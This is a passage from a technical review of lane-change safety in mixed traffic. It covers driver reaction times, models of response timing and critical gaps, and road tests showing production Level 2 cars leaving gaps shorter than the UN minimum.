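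Researchers can build adaptation into a simulation, but then it becomes another assumption. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung and Talebpour, 2025) used game theory to classify 7,636 recorded lane changes by whether each side cooperated, then simulated many rounds of such encounters. Cooperation grew over time at every share of automated vehicles. The simulated drivers meet the same kind of situation repeatedly and adjust to the payoffs, whereas a motorway driver usually doesn't meet the same car twice and may not know that a car is automated.

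## Experiments with human drivers: reaction time and accepted gaps

Simulated followers react after a delay that researchers set. Researchers measure real drivers' reaction times by staging hazards in driving simulators and on test tracks, and by studying recordings from volunteers' own cars.

Small differences in reaction time affect how hard a following driver must brake. Suppose a car has moved in ahead of a follower that is closing at 8 m/s (29 km/h), and the car holds its speed. The table shows how much the gap shrinks before the follower responds, and how hard the follower must then brake to avoid contact. The three reaction times are the braking delay of UNECE's reference driver, the longer delay in UNECE's gap formula, and the time American road designers allow for reaction when calculating stopping distances.

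| Follower's reaction time | Distance closed before responding | Braking needed from a 30 m gap | Braking needed from a 20 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 6.0 m | 1.3 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 11.2 m | 1.7 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 20.0 m | 3.2 m/s² | collision |

With a 30 m gap, all three following drivers can avoid a crash without an emergency stop. With a 20 m gap, the slowest to react reaches the other car's bumper before starting to brake.

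### Measured reaction times

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 160 sources on reaction time by the German Federal Highway Research Institute. The institute found that drivers brake after about 0.7 s when they expect to have to, and after 1.0 to 1.5 s when the event surprises them. Moving the foot to the brake pedal usually takes 0.15 to 0.3 s of this time. Steering starts 0.1 to 0.2 s sooner than braking.

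Averages from individual experiments vary far more. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues compared four simulator studies in which the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly. They used only each driver's first braking event, because drivers expect the later ones.

| Drivers | Headway when the vehicle ahead braked | Its braking | Mean response time |
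|---|---|---|---|
| 10, in cars | 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 1.04 s |
| 48, in trucks | 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 1.82 s |
| 20, in cars | 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.18 s |
| 8, in cars | 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.16 s |

The slowest group took three times as long as the fastest. It also had the longest headway, and so the least need to hurry.

In a cut-in, the other car's sideways movement gives the follower an earlier warning. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) examined 249 normal and 77 dangerous cut-ins. Most followers pressed the brake at about the moment the other car reached the lane line, and they braked earlier in the dangerous cases.

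*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examines 38 near-crashes in which a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked. The recordings come from SHRP2, a US study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In 63 percent of the cases, the driver behind began to slow while the other car was still entirely in its original lane. The median driver began to slow when the other car was 0.23 m short of the lane line.

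Olleja and colleagues then removed the human's response from each case and let UNECE's two driver models take over the following car. The reference driver usually responded later than the human had, by a median of 0.5 s, and it crashed in three cases. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the reference driver's delay is the same however fast the other car moves. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed. It responded a median of 0.7 s before the human, and in one case it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

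The comparison favors the humans in two ways. Olleja and colleagues chose near-crashes, so the human drivers could not have a worse record than the models. They also set the start of the human response at a deceleration of 0.2 m/s², which a driver can reach by lifting off the accelerator, whereas the reference driver has no such early stage. However, the drivers were ordinary volunteers, two-thirds of them under 35, and a "competent and careful" model should not be slower than they are. The study also adds to the evidence from Mattas and colleagues, whose German recordings contained only everyday driving.

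Drivers who have to respond to a sudden cut-in nearly always brake. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) reports that all drivers braked in the slowest group, which had a median speed of 93 km/h. In the faster groups, at up to 122 km/h, about 10 percent steered instead. This casts some doubt on the benchmark by Dona and colleagues, which assumes that a careful driver swerves.

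### Why there is no single reaction time

A measured reaction time depends on when the experimenter starts the clock. In a laboratory this is easy to decide, because a light comes on and the participant presses a pedal. A lane change has no equally clear starting point. The clock could start when the car's indicator comes on, when the car first moves sideways, when it reaches the line, or when the driver behind can see that the gap is closing. In a 5 s lane change, nearly 2 s pass between the first sideways movement and reaching the line, so two researchers could report reaction times for the same driver that differ by that much.

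The last of those starting points comes surprisingly late. Drivers judge closing partly from looming, the rate at which the image of the vehicle ahead grows:

looming = width of the vehicle × closing speed ÷ gap²

Engström and colleagues treat looming below 0.005 radians per second as invisible. In the earlier example, a car changes lanes at 100 km/h in front of a follower at 130 km/h. At the legal minimum gap of 51 m, a car 1.8 m wide looms at 1.8 × 8.33 ÷ 51² = 0.006 radians per second, so the follower's driver can only just see that the gap is closing. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h, the legal minimum is 107 m and the looming is 0.003 radians per second. The driver cannot see that the gap is closing until it has shrunk to 84 m, more than a second later. Until then, the driver's best clues are the indicator and the sideways movement, and the driver cannot tell from either how slow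 the car is.

Drivers also anticipate. Someone who sees a car come up behind a lorry and indicate may ease off before the car starts to move over. That driver has no reaction time in the usual sense, because there was no sudden event. Experiments can accidentally create the same effect when they repeat emergencies. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulator studies that put each participant through several emergencies. In one, the collision rate was markedly higher in the first emergency than in the seven that followed. In another, from 1991, response times were significantly shorter in later trials. A study that stages ten cut-ins for each driver therefore probably makes drivers look quicker than they would be on an ordinary commute.

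Drivers also respond faster when the situation is more urgent, as the simulator table suggests. Engström and colleagues cite an analysis of published experiments with braking lead vehicles, in which average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s. The headway when the lead vehicle braked explained 88 percent of the differences between studies. Drivers close behind respond quickly because the image of the lead vehicle grows quickly, while drivers further back have time to wait.

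Waiting can be sensible when the other driver's intention is unclear. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response in drivers who face an oncoming car in their lane. Johnson and colleagues staged such conflicts in a simulator, with one emergency per participant. When the oncoming car's path left a fairly certain way out, drivers reliably took it. When its path was hard to predict, they were less decisive and typically crashed.

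These were head-on conflicts, which are faster and less predictable than cut-ins. But an automated car whose planner keeps revising its decision can drift to the line, stop and drift back, and the driver behind may then face the same uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues also warn against judging a driver's choice by how it turned out, since the driver did not know what the other car would do next.

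### Response timing as a build-up of surprise

Engström and colleagues, most of them at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, propose measuring reaction time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. The driver of the following car may at first expect, for instance, that the car in the next lane will stay there. Each sideways movement is evidence against this, and when enough has built up, the driver stops believing it and brakes. Evidence builds up faster in a violent cut-in than in a slow drift, so the driver responds faster.

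To turn this into numbers, the researchers marked two moments in recorded conflicts. The first is the earliest surprising evidence, and the second is when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. They call the time between the two the ramp-up time. They fitted a straight line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2 in which the driver was unimpaired and looking at the road:

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

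For a cut-in, the ramp-up runs from the first sideways movement until the car starts to cross the line. Applying the formula to the lane changes worked out earlier gives these average responses:

| Duration of the lane change | Ramp-up time | Predicted response after the first movement | Relative to reaching the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | at about the same moment |
| 5 s | 1.8 s | 1.5 s | 0.3 s before |
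| 7 s | 2.5 s | 1.8 s | 0.7 s before |

In the 5 s lane change, the car is still about 0.3 m short of the line when the follower responds, close to the median of 0.23 m in Olleja and colleagues' near-crashes. The agreement is encouraging but could be coincidence, because the formula comes from rear-end conflicts and the near-crashes were more abrupt than a 5 s lane change. The 1.4 s that UNECE's gap rule allows from the first visible movement looks about right for an average attentive driver, but the average is a weak basis for a safety rule because many attentive drivers will be slower.

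The line also fits loosely, since ramp-up time explains about 30 percent of the variation between the 36 drivers. For the four simulator studies, the formula gives 0.94 s for the quickest group, which took 1.04 s, but 2.36 s for the slowest, which took 3.16 s. It is still more accurate than a constant 1.25 s, a standard value for reactions to brake lights, which would be 1.91 s too short for the slowest group.

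Another weakness is that people have to mark the two moments by watching video. Engström and colleagues had two people mark each event and discuss any difference of 0.3 s or more, which is a large tolerance when the whole response takes about a second. They admit that their threshold for complete evidence, a looming of 0.05 radians per second, is somewhat arbitrary.

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, tried to replace the human judgement with a neural network that has learned from real traffic where vehicles tend to go next. The software compares each vehicle's movement with what the network predicted a second or two before. The simplest measure is:

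surprise = −ln(probability the network gave to what happened)

Another measure, Bayesian surprise, compares the belief before and after new evidence. With only two possibilities, that the car cuts in or stays in its lane, and with p as the probability of a cut-in before the evidence and q after it:

surprise = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If the driver behind gives a cut-in a 2 percent chance and the car's movement raises that to 90 percent, the surprise is 3.2. If the indicator had already raised the chance to 60 percent, the surprise would be 1.7 when the indicator came on and only 0.2 when the car moved. Most of the surprise would then come up to three seconds before the crossing, when the driver can still respond by easing off. If the indicator starts only when the car moves, the driver doesn't get this early warning.

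Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tested four measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a sudden stop during a turn. The measures peaked at roughly the right moments, but the peaks began earlier when the software compared the present with an older prediction. The point from which reaction time is measured therefore still depends on a setting that someone has to choose.

Waymo uses this line of work to judge its own driverless (Level 4) cars. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a model that estimates when an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict would respond. No real person drives like that all the time, so NIEON sets a higher standard than the average driver.

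In June 2026 the company announced a successor, ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. According to Waymo (2026), ReD also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, and can slow down early to avoid a conflict. It needs no human annotation, so it can run on thousands of test scenarios. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, the research paper behind it, argues that earlier models could not capture the choice, timing and execution of a response together across scenarios.

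ReD addresses the main fault that Olleja and colleagues found in UNECE's reference driver, whose reaction delay does not depend on urgency. However, Waymo developed ReD, and its own cars will be measured against it. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check ReD against the 38 near-crashes or similar data. Regulators should want to see the results of such a check before they adopt it.

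### Drivers who supervise the car

Several simulator studies found that people respond more slowly when they supervise a Level 2 system than when they drive. Paula and colleagues cite one in which a system failed to respond to a braking vehicle ahead, and drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 s longer to brake than in manual driving. In another, a strong crosswind pushed the car out of its lane. Supervising drivers began to steer after 1.27 s on average (SD 0.61 s), while those already steering took 0.69 s (SD 0.30 s). Experience may help, since one study found that drivers who knew the system's limits braked about as fast as manual drivers.

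Paula and colleagues ran a simulator test with 32 people supervising a Level 2 system. The system failed to follow a curve and let the car run into the oncoming lane, as the researchers had seen production cars do on a real road. None of the drivers kept the car in its lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 s, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

Those reaction times leave little margin in an assisted lane change. In the 5 s lane change with the minimum 3 s of signalling, the car starts to move sideways 1.2 s after the indicator comes on. To stay out of the target lane with gentle steering, it has to begin turning back within about 1.5 s of that first movement. A driver who checks the mirror at the first flash therefore has about 2.7 s to start steering back. A driver who notices the problem only when the car moves, and then needs 1.74 s to react,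 will end up partly in the target lane. Steering harder would shorten the excursion but could lead to overcorrecting.

Drivers can also fail to correct a car's mistake. In the same study, the car's emergency brakes came on for no reason, and 25 of the 32 people did not override them with the accelerator, although half of all participants had received the same information as in a real car's manual. If this happened just after a lane change, the vehicle behind would have to respond to the braking.

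Some of the longest takeover times in the literature come from situations without urgency. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a simulator study in which drivers in such situations took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to resume control. It also cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which found that takeover time depends on the time available, the driver's other activities, the urgency of the situation and the form of the warning. A single average takeover time is therefore no more useful than a single reaction time.

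Posture alone can double a driver's reaction time. In *Driving Behavior during Takeover Request of Autonomous Vehicle*, Muto, Oikawa and colleagues (2022) asked 20 young men to take over from a simulated Level 3 system when a box fell off a lorry ahead. The men took an average of 0.80 s to get a foot to the brake if they had been facing forward with both feet on the floor, and 1.69 s if they had been sitting cross-legged and turned towards the passenger seat. They knew that a warning would come within about three minutes, so these times are probably shorter than they would be in ordinary driving.

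Few experiments have tested the lane change itself. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018), 29 people overtook slower cars on a simulated motorway. On average, they switched on the indicator 6.0 s after the slower car appeared when driving manually, and after 7.1 s when they first had to take back control from a Level 2 system. After taking back control, they also held a less steady speed and position. When the system carried out the lane change on the driver's command, the indicator came on after 5.9 s, about as quickly as in manual driving.

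Madigan and colleagues called this last version Level 3, but drivers had to monitor it, which makes it closer to a driver-initiated lane change at Level 2. The experiment shows that taking over makes people's driving rougher. Because the lane they moved into was always empty, it cannot show whether they would fail to notice a fast vehicle approaching from behind in that lane.

The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulator Study Found Participants Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 96 people had to leave a blocked lane. Twelve hit another vehicle while changing lanes, and the odds of a crash were 84 percent lower with a Level 3 system that could change lanes by itself. If the two groups were equal in size, there were about two crashes with the system and ten without it. With so few crashes, the true reduction in odds could be anywhere from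 about 20 to 97 percent. The result also depends partly on how well the researchers programmed the simulated system to change lanes.

Wang and Zhou's data from everyday driving provide a check on these findings. They contain 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds of them from carmakers' own systems and the rest from the open-source openpilot. Each clip covers the 10 s before and after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane.

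In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, usually by less than a tenth of a second. On the road, drivers mostly take over because they have seen something, without any warning, so there is often no takeover request from which to measure reaction time, as there is in simulators.

Taking over also did not end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 s after the switch-off than in the 5 s before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after the switch-off. This delay is not a reaction time, since most drivers had already started to respond.

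Of 749 takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed as safety-critical, 82 involved a sudden cut-in. They do not estimate how often this happens per mile, and they cannot tell whether the system would have handled the cut-in if the driver had not taken over. They also removed clips in which the driver was changing lanes. The full collection has 2,581 of these clips, which could show how drivers recover when an assisted lane change goes wrong, a situation that simulator studies have rarely examined.

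### Estimating a critical gap

A follower's reaction time limits how small a gap can safely be, but drivers may take smaller ones. Researchers cannot directly observe a driver's critical gap, the smallest gap the driver would accept, because they see only which gaps the driver took and refused. If a driver on a slip road refuses gaps of 0.8, 1.3 and 1.0 s and takes one of 1.9 s, the critical gap lies between 1.3 and 1.9 s.

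The average accepted gap overestimates the shortest gap drivers will accept, because drivers also accept gaps much longer than they need. Raff's method, from 1950, finds the gap length at which the number of shorter gaps drivers accepted equals the number of longer gaps they refused. It is simple, but cautious drivers can influence the result more than bold drivers because they refuse many gaps before they accept one.

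The maximum-likelihood method uses only two gaps for each driver, the accepted one and the largest refused one. It assumes that critical gaps follow some distribution across drivers, often a log-normal one, and searches for the version that makes the observed choices most probable:

likelihood = product over all drivers of [F(accepted gap) − F(largest refused gap)]

F(x) is the share of drivers whose critical gap is below x. The method assumes that each driver's critical gap stays constant, which is less plausible in mandatory lane changes. For example, a driver who refuses a 2.0 s gap early on the slip road and accepts a 1.6 s gap near its end has lowered their critical gap.

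Experiments often use logistic regression, which allows for inconsistency. It estimates the chance that a driver accepts a given gap:

chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × gap))

The critical gap is the length a driver is equally likely to accept or reject, −a ÷ b. The formula can include factors other than gap length, such as the other vehicle's speed or whether the driver believes that vehicle is automated.

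### Whether people accept smaller gaps near automated vehicles

If people think an automated car will always brake for them, they may cut in closer ahead of it. At 100 km/h, cutting in 0.3 s closer shortens the gap by about 8 m, the distance a follower closing at 8 m/s gains in one second.

Studies conflict on whether drivers accept smaller gaps with automated cars. In a controlled field test by Soni and colleagues, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps with a car they believed was automated than with one they believed was human-driven. Trende and colleagues found the same. However, Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024) point out in *In the driver's mind* that both teams told participants beforehand how the automated cars would behave. Three other studies gave no such information and found no difference.

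Mohammad and colleagues studied overtaking on a two-lane rural road with 30 people in a simulator. Participants followed a slow car, pulled out to look, and then either overtook or dropped back. The gap in this experiment is the space before an oncoming car arrives, so the numbers do not transfer to motorway lane changes.

In one session, the drivers believed that the oncoming car was automated. In the other, an experimenter sat at a second simulator and pretended to drive the car. The car followed the same programmed behaviours in both sessions, so any difference would have come from the drivers' belief alone.

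There was no measurable difference over 3,438 decisions, though the experiment could have missed a small one. Converted into time, the regression estimate is that people wanted about 0.4 s more in front of the supposedly automated car, on a critical gap of about 9 s, with a margin of error from 0.4 s less to 1.2 s more. A large shift towards bolder overtaking is therefore unlikely in this group as a whole, but some individuals differed substantially between the two sessions. The result is also limited to drivers aged 18 to 35 in a simulator with one screen.

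The same regression shows something that may matter more than the label on the car. These are the approximate chances that a typical participant overtook:

| Distance to the oncoming car | Time until it arrived | Its speed | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 m | 10 s | 55 km/h | 78% |
| 280 m | 6 s | 120 km/h | 53% |
| 240 m | 10 s | 40 km/h | 35% |
| 240 m | 6 s | 100 km/h | 14% |

People were more likely to overtake with 6 s available and the oncoming car 280 m away than with 10 s available and the oncoming car 240 m away. They relied on distance and gave too little weight to speed. If drivers judge motorway gaps in the mirror in the same way, they will misjudge fast followers, whether a person or an automated system is driving the following car.

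So recognising a vehicle as automated does not seem to change the gaps people accept, but their expectations of how it will behave may. The evidence for an effect of expectations is thinner, because participants who hear that automated cars are careful may guess what the experimenters hope to see, and 18 drivers is a small sample. But people on real roads do hear about automated cars, and in cities with driverless taxis they learn from experience whether those cars give way. The studies that told participants what to expect may therefore be closer to future traffic than those that did not. Pan and colleagues' simulated merges also suggest that expectations matter, since the room that defensive drivers left depended on how much they trusted the automated car.

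Mohammad and colleagues also tested whether an automated car can encourage a driver to overtake by slowing down. In some trials the oncoming car braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for 2 s and then returned to its original speed. Neither braking rate changed how often people overtook or how quickly they decided, although similar braking had influenced drivers at junctions in earlier work. An automated car that slows briefly to let another driver in ahead of it may have to keep the gap open for longer before that driver responds.

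## Road tests of production cars

On the road, the manufacturer's software chooses the gap at which a production car changes lanes, whereas researchers choose it in a simulator. Only a few independent teams have measured the resulting lane changes. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete measurements, from tests of six production cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University ran the tests in autumn 2024. The Centre went to the United States because cars there already had functions that the UN rules did not yet allow.

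### Six cars on Interstate 24

The six cars, all with recent Level 2 systems, drove up and down a four-mile stretch in ordinary traffic for a week. Each carried a safety driver and at least one passenger, who took notes and kept in touch with the other cars. Satellite positioning and motion sensors recorded the cars' paths. Cameras filmed the road and the instrument panel so the team could check afterwards whether the driver or the system had been steering.

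Five of the cars, labelled A to E, changed lanes when the driver asked them to. Car D could also propose a lane change and wait for confirmation, and car E could start one without asking. Car F's lane-change function worked only on certain roads, which did not include this stretch, so people made all of its lane changes.

The team identified 692 manual and assisted lane changes. In 161 of them, another test car was less than 100 m behind in the target lane. The team staged many of these by placing one test car in the target lane while another changed lanes near it. Cars D and E were being used in other experiments at the time, so only cars A, B and C produced enough data to judge the gaps.

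### How the cars moved

Car D finished a lane change in about 5 s. The other four took 7 s or more and moved sideways more slowly than most of the safety drivers did. Manual lane changes still took longer on average than the automated ones that drivers requested, probably because people move across quickly and then settle slowly into the new lane.

Each system changed lanes in nearly the same way every time, whatever the car's forward speed. Mattas and colleagues measured this by taking the median sideways speed at every tenth of a second and adding up how far each lane change departed from it. The total was under 1 m for most assisted lane changes, while the manual ones clustered around 1 m. The real difference is probably larger, because the team had discarded many manual lane changes in which the driver moved over in steps while negotiating for space.

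A simple curve reproduces the movement:

sideways speed = (a ÷ 2) × [1 + cos(π × (t − c) ÷ w)]

Here a is the peak sideways speed and c is the moment it occurs. The width w has one value before the peak and another after it, because most of the cars took less time to reach the peak than to settle into the new lane. The sideways distance moved is a × (sum of the two widths) ÷ 2, which gives 3.7 m for car A, about the width of a standard American lane (3.66 m). The figures below come from the same fitted values and assume a car 1.8 m wide.

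| Car | Peak sideways speed | Whole movement | Peak sideways acceleration | First movement to reaching the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 m/s | 8.4 s | 0.4 m/s² | 2.9 s |
| B | 0.77 m/s | 10.0 s | 0.3 m/s² | 3.3 s |
| C | 0.91 m/s | 8.0 s | 0.4 m/s² | 2.7 s |
| D | 1.34 m/s | 5.6 s | 0.8 m/s² | 2.0 s |
| E | 0.87 m/s | 8.9 s | 0.4 m/s² | 2.8 s |

The curves last longer than the measured lane changes because they include a very slow beginning and end. Even car D stays well below Regulation 171's limit of 1.5 m/s². None of the safety drivers or passengers, who rotated between the cars, complained that car D felt unsafe or uncomfortable. However, car D gives the driver behind about a second less warning than the other cars do. With all the cars, that driver gets less warning than the last column shows, because the cars move so slowly at first. Car A, for example, moves only about 5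 cm in its first second.

The lane changes that Car E started on its own sometimes took longer than the ones its driver requested. Mattas and colleagues suggest that the developer may have allowed time for the driver to notice what the car was doing.

### Three checks on the gap

Mattas and colleagues judged the gaps that cars A, B and C left in three ways. They compared the distance to the follower with the minimum in Regulation 171, used the Fuzzy Safety Model to grade each lane change as easy, medium or hard for an attentive follower, and looked at how hard the following safety driver had actually braked.

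The systems and the people driving the same cars often left less than the UN minimum distance. Car C complied most often. No American rule required this distance, so the results show what manufacturers choose without a required minimum, rather than a fault in the cars.

The check was also lenient when a follower was closing fast, because the team measured the distance when the car began to move sideways rather than when it reached the line. If a follower was 51 m back at that moment and closing at 8.33 m/s, as in the example used for the approval rules, it could be only 27 m back when Car A reached the line up to 2.9 s later, unless it slowed. Regulation 171 requires 43 m at the line. The timing of the measurement makes no difference if the follower is travelling at the same speed as the car ahead.

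Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, all three systems made lane changes of medium difficulty, meaning that an attentive driver behind has to brake moderately to keep a safe distance. Car C was slightly gentler than the other two. Human drivers' lane changes caused the same kind of braking.

The recorded braking was milder than either comparison would suggest. Many following vehicles never slowed at more than 0.5 m/s², which the team counted as no real braking, and nearly all the rest stayed below 3 m/s². Car A's system caused braking more often than the other two systems did.

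Gentle braking can still disturb traffic, because the next driver back may brake a little harder, and the one after that harder still. Keane and Gao (2019), in *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics*, cite two analyses of the same recordings from Interstate 80 in California. One traced every wave of slowing traffic to a lane change, and the other traced 16 of 18. At a different site, the second analysis traced only 12 of 35 waves to lane changes, so the share varies widely between roads.

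### The hard case

One assisted lane change by car A stood out on two checks. It was graded hard under the Fuzzy Safety Model, meaning the follower needed strong braking to avoid a crash, and it was the only one in which the follower braked harder than 3 m/s². People in the cars involved said at the time that it was unsafe. The team did not try to reproduce it, because they were on a public motorway with other people around.

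Mattas and colleagues argue that the same thing presumably happens to ordinary owners, since the system behaves so predictably. That is plausible but goes a little beyond their data. They showed that the sideways movement is repeatable, but not that car A accepts the same gap every time. A single case without repetition also can't show how often this happens.

A larger worry is over-reliance. The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to notice a bad gap and take over, but a driver who has watched the system make many good lane changes has little reason to check the mirror before the next one. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, calls this a paradox, because people supervise a system carefully when it fails regularly but tend to stop paying attention when it nearly always works. Mütze writes for the European Transport Safety Council, which opposes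 system-initiated lane changes at Level 2, but evidence supports the concern. In one study that Mütze cites, drivers experienced with assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually.

Mütze also objects that the 2024 UN rules allow up to 5 s of distraction, a limit that later drafts shorten. If car E signalled for 3 s before reaching the line in a system-initiated lane change, a driver who looked away when the signal started and looked back 5 s later would find the car about two-thirds of the way into the next lane.

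### Whether drivers can correct the car

Engineers call a fault controllable if an ordinary driver can correct it in time. The Joint Research Centre presented studies of controllability and driver reactiveness in July 2025, according to a list of documents from UNECE's task force on driver assistance. It had presented its tests of Level 2 vehicles in April and a study of how well driver monitoring works in May. In December it proposed that manufacturers report system-initiated manoeuvres that occur while the driver is disengaged. Such reports could provide a count of bad lane changes among ordinary owners, which the Interstate 24 campaign lacks.

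Evidence is mixed on whether keeping hands on the wheel matters. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which 61 people supervised a modified Jeep on a closed track at up to 110 km/h. Whether their hands were on or off the wheel significantly affected how well they controlled the car. A report published by VDA, the German car industry's association, found that hands-free drivers took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits, provided a camera checked where they were looking.

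The two findings may be compatible, since a driver can react just as quickly and still correct the steering less well. Neither is conclusive for lane changes. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* describes the UN's check as a test of whether the driver is looking ahead, but the danger in a lane change usually comes from behind the car.

### Why followers brake less than the models predict

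After a lane change, drivers accept an unusually short gap for a while and widen it gradually, a behavior traffic researchers call relaxation. Mattas and colleagues use it to explain why the safety drivers on Interstate 24 braked so little.

Most car-following models treat a short gap as an emergency whenever it appears. Keane and Gao correct this by feeding the model a gap that shrinks slowly from the old value to the new one:

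gap used by the model = actual gap + (old gap − new gap) × (1 − t ÷ c)

Here t is the time since the lane change and c is the relaxation time. The correction fades to nothing when t reaches c.

With the values used earlier in the report, a follower in the Intelligent Driver Model settles 37 m behind its leader at 100 km/h. If a car moves in 20 m ahead of the follower at the same speed, the model without relaxation immediately brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a relaxation time of 8.7 s, its braking never exceeds about 0.1 m/s², and the gap has grown by only about 3 m when the relaxation ends. The Fuzzy Safety Model, in the version that Regulation 157 uses, would brake at 4 m/s² for the same cut-in.

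Keane and Gao found a median relaxation time of 8.7 s when they fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recorded American motorway traffic. The mean was 21.1 s because some drivers took far longer. A simpler model gave a median of 15.3 s, so the figure depends partly on the model and is not a direct measurement of patience. Among vehicles affected by lane changes, including relaxation raised the share whose simulated acceleration stayed within realistic limits from 57 to 77 percent. Earlier, in *LMRS*, Schakel, Knoop and van Arem had built relaxation into a lane-change model by letting drivers temporarily accept a shorter headway.

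Relaxation makes mild braking a poor sign of a safe lane change. In the example, the follower spends more than 8 s at a headway of about 0.8 s or less. If the car ahead made an emergency stop and the follower braked equally hard 1.4 s later, the follower would need a gap of 39 m to avoid a crash but has little more than 20 m. In Keane and Gao's simulations, relaxation occasionally caused a collision when the new leader slowed suddenly just after the lane change, and they had to add a safeguard.

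The following drivers on Interstate 24 were also atypical, because they were safety drivers in the same experiment, in contact with the car ahead and often expecting it to change lanes. A driver with no warning might brake later and harder. The braking data therefore cover only well-prepared drivers, on one road, behind three models of car.

### A European car under the UN rules

The cars in Nashville had no legal minimum gap to keep, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether cars with UN approval keep to theirs. In March 2026, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues tested this on the A31 motorway between Dijon and Nancy (*Beyond the Proving Ground*, 2026). Most of the team work at the Joint Research Centre, and they did not need the manufacturer's help.

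The tests used one production car approved under Regulation 79, the older steering rule, and two other cars to set up each encounter. The first followed the test car in the same lane at a fixed distance, to keep other traffic out and to act as a marker. The second approached in the next lane, carrying a laser scanner on its roof. When the second car drew level with the marker car, the test car's driver requested a lane change. Speeds ranged from 100 to 130 km/h and following distances from 20 to 60 m.

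The test car completed 18 of the 27 lane changes and cancelled nine. It correctly cancelled some because the approaching car was too close, but it cancelled at least one when there was room. In six of the completed lane changes, the approaching car was closer than the legal distance when the test car reached the line. In three of these six, the shortfall was larger than measurement error could explain, at 99 percent confidence.

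All six happened when the approaching car was only slightly faster, and the one-second margin then makes up nearly all of the legal distance. With the test car at 110 km/h and the other at 115 km/h, the formula gives 31 m, of which less than 1 m covers reaction and braking. The software may have treated a car that was barely closing as no threat. None of the testers thought any of the six was dangerous, and at such small speed differences the approaching driver hardly needed to brake. But the margin is meant to cover what happens after the lane change, such as the test car braking for a queue.

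The test used a single car and a small number of runs. Some of the measurements are also rough, because the team marked the moment of crossing by eye from video, to the nearest second. At a closing speed of 1.4 m/s, a one-second error shifts the gap by only 1.4 m, less than it would with a fast follower.

Such results are unsurprising given the approval procedure. Cellina and colleagues point out that Regulation 79 requires only one test of whether the system cancels a critical lane change, and that this test takes place on a proving ground below 100 km/h. All six shortfalls occurred outside those conditions. Many of these systems also work only on mapped motorways, so outsiders cannot check them on a test track without the manufacturer's help.

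### When the follower is also automated

The gap rule is based on a human driver following the lane-changing car, but the follower may well be using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. *openACC* (2020), a database of experiments by the Joint Research Centre, includes estimates of how fast such systems respond. The researchers drove 11 models in lines of cars on Italian motorways and a Swedish test track. They estimated each car's response time as the delay at which its acceleration best matched the speed difference to the car in front.

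The shortest delay for each model ranged from 1.6 s for a Hyundai to 2.6 s for a BMW, and eight of the 11 models fell between 1.7 and 1.9 s. All 11 delays exceed the 1.4 s that Regulation 171 allows for a human. These are estimates for ordinary driving, and automatic emergency braking is a separate function that should act faster.

Suppose a car at 100 km/h reaches the lane line when a follower at 130 km/h is 43 m behind, which is the legal minimum, and the follower's cruise control starts to respond only then. If the follower brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of 1.6 s, the gap falls to 18 m. With a delay of 2.6 s, it falls to 10 m, or about a third of a second. There is no collision in either case, but the longer delay removes most of the one-second margin.

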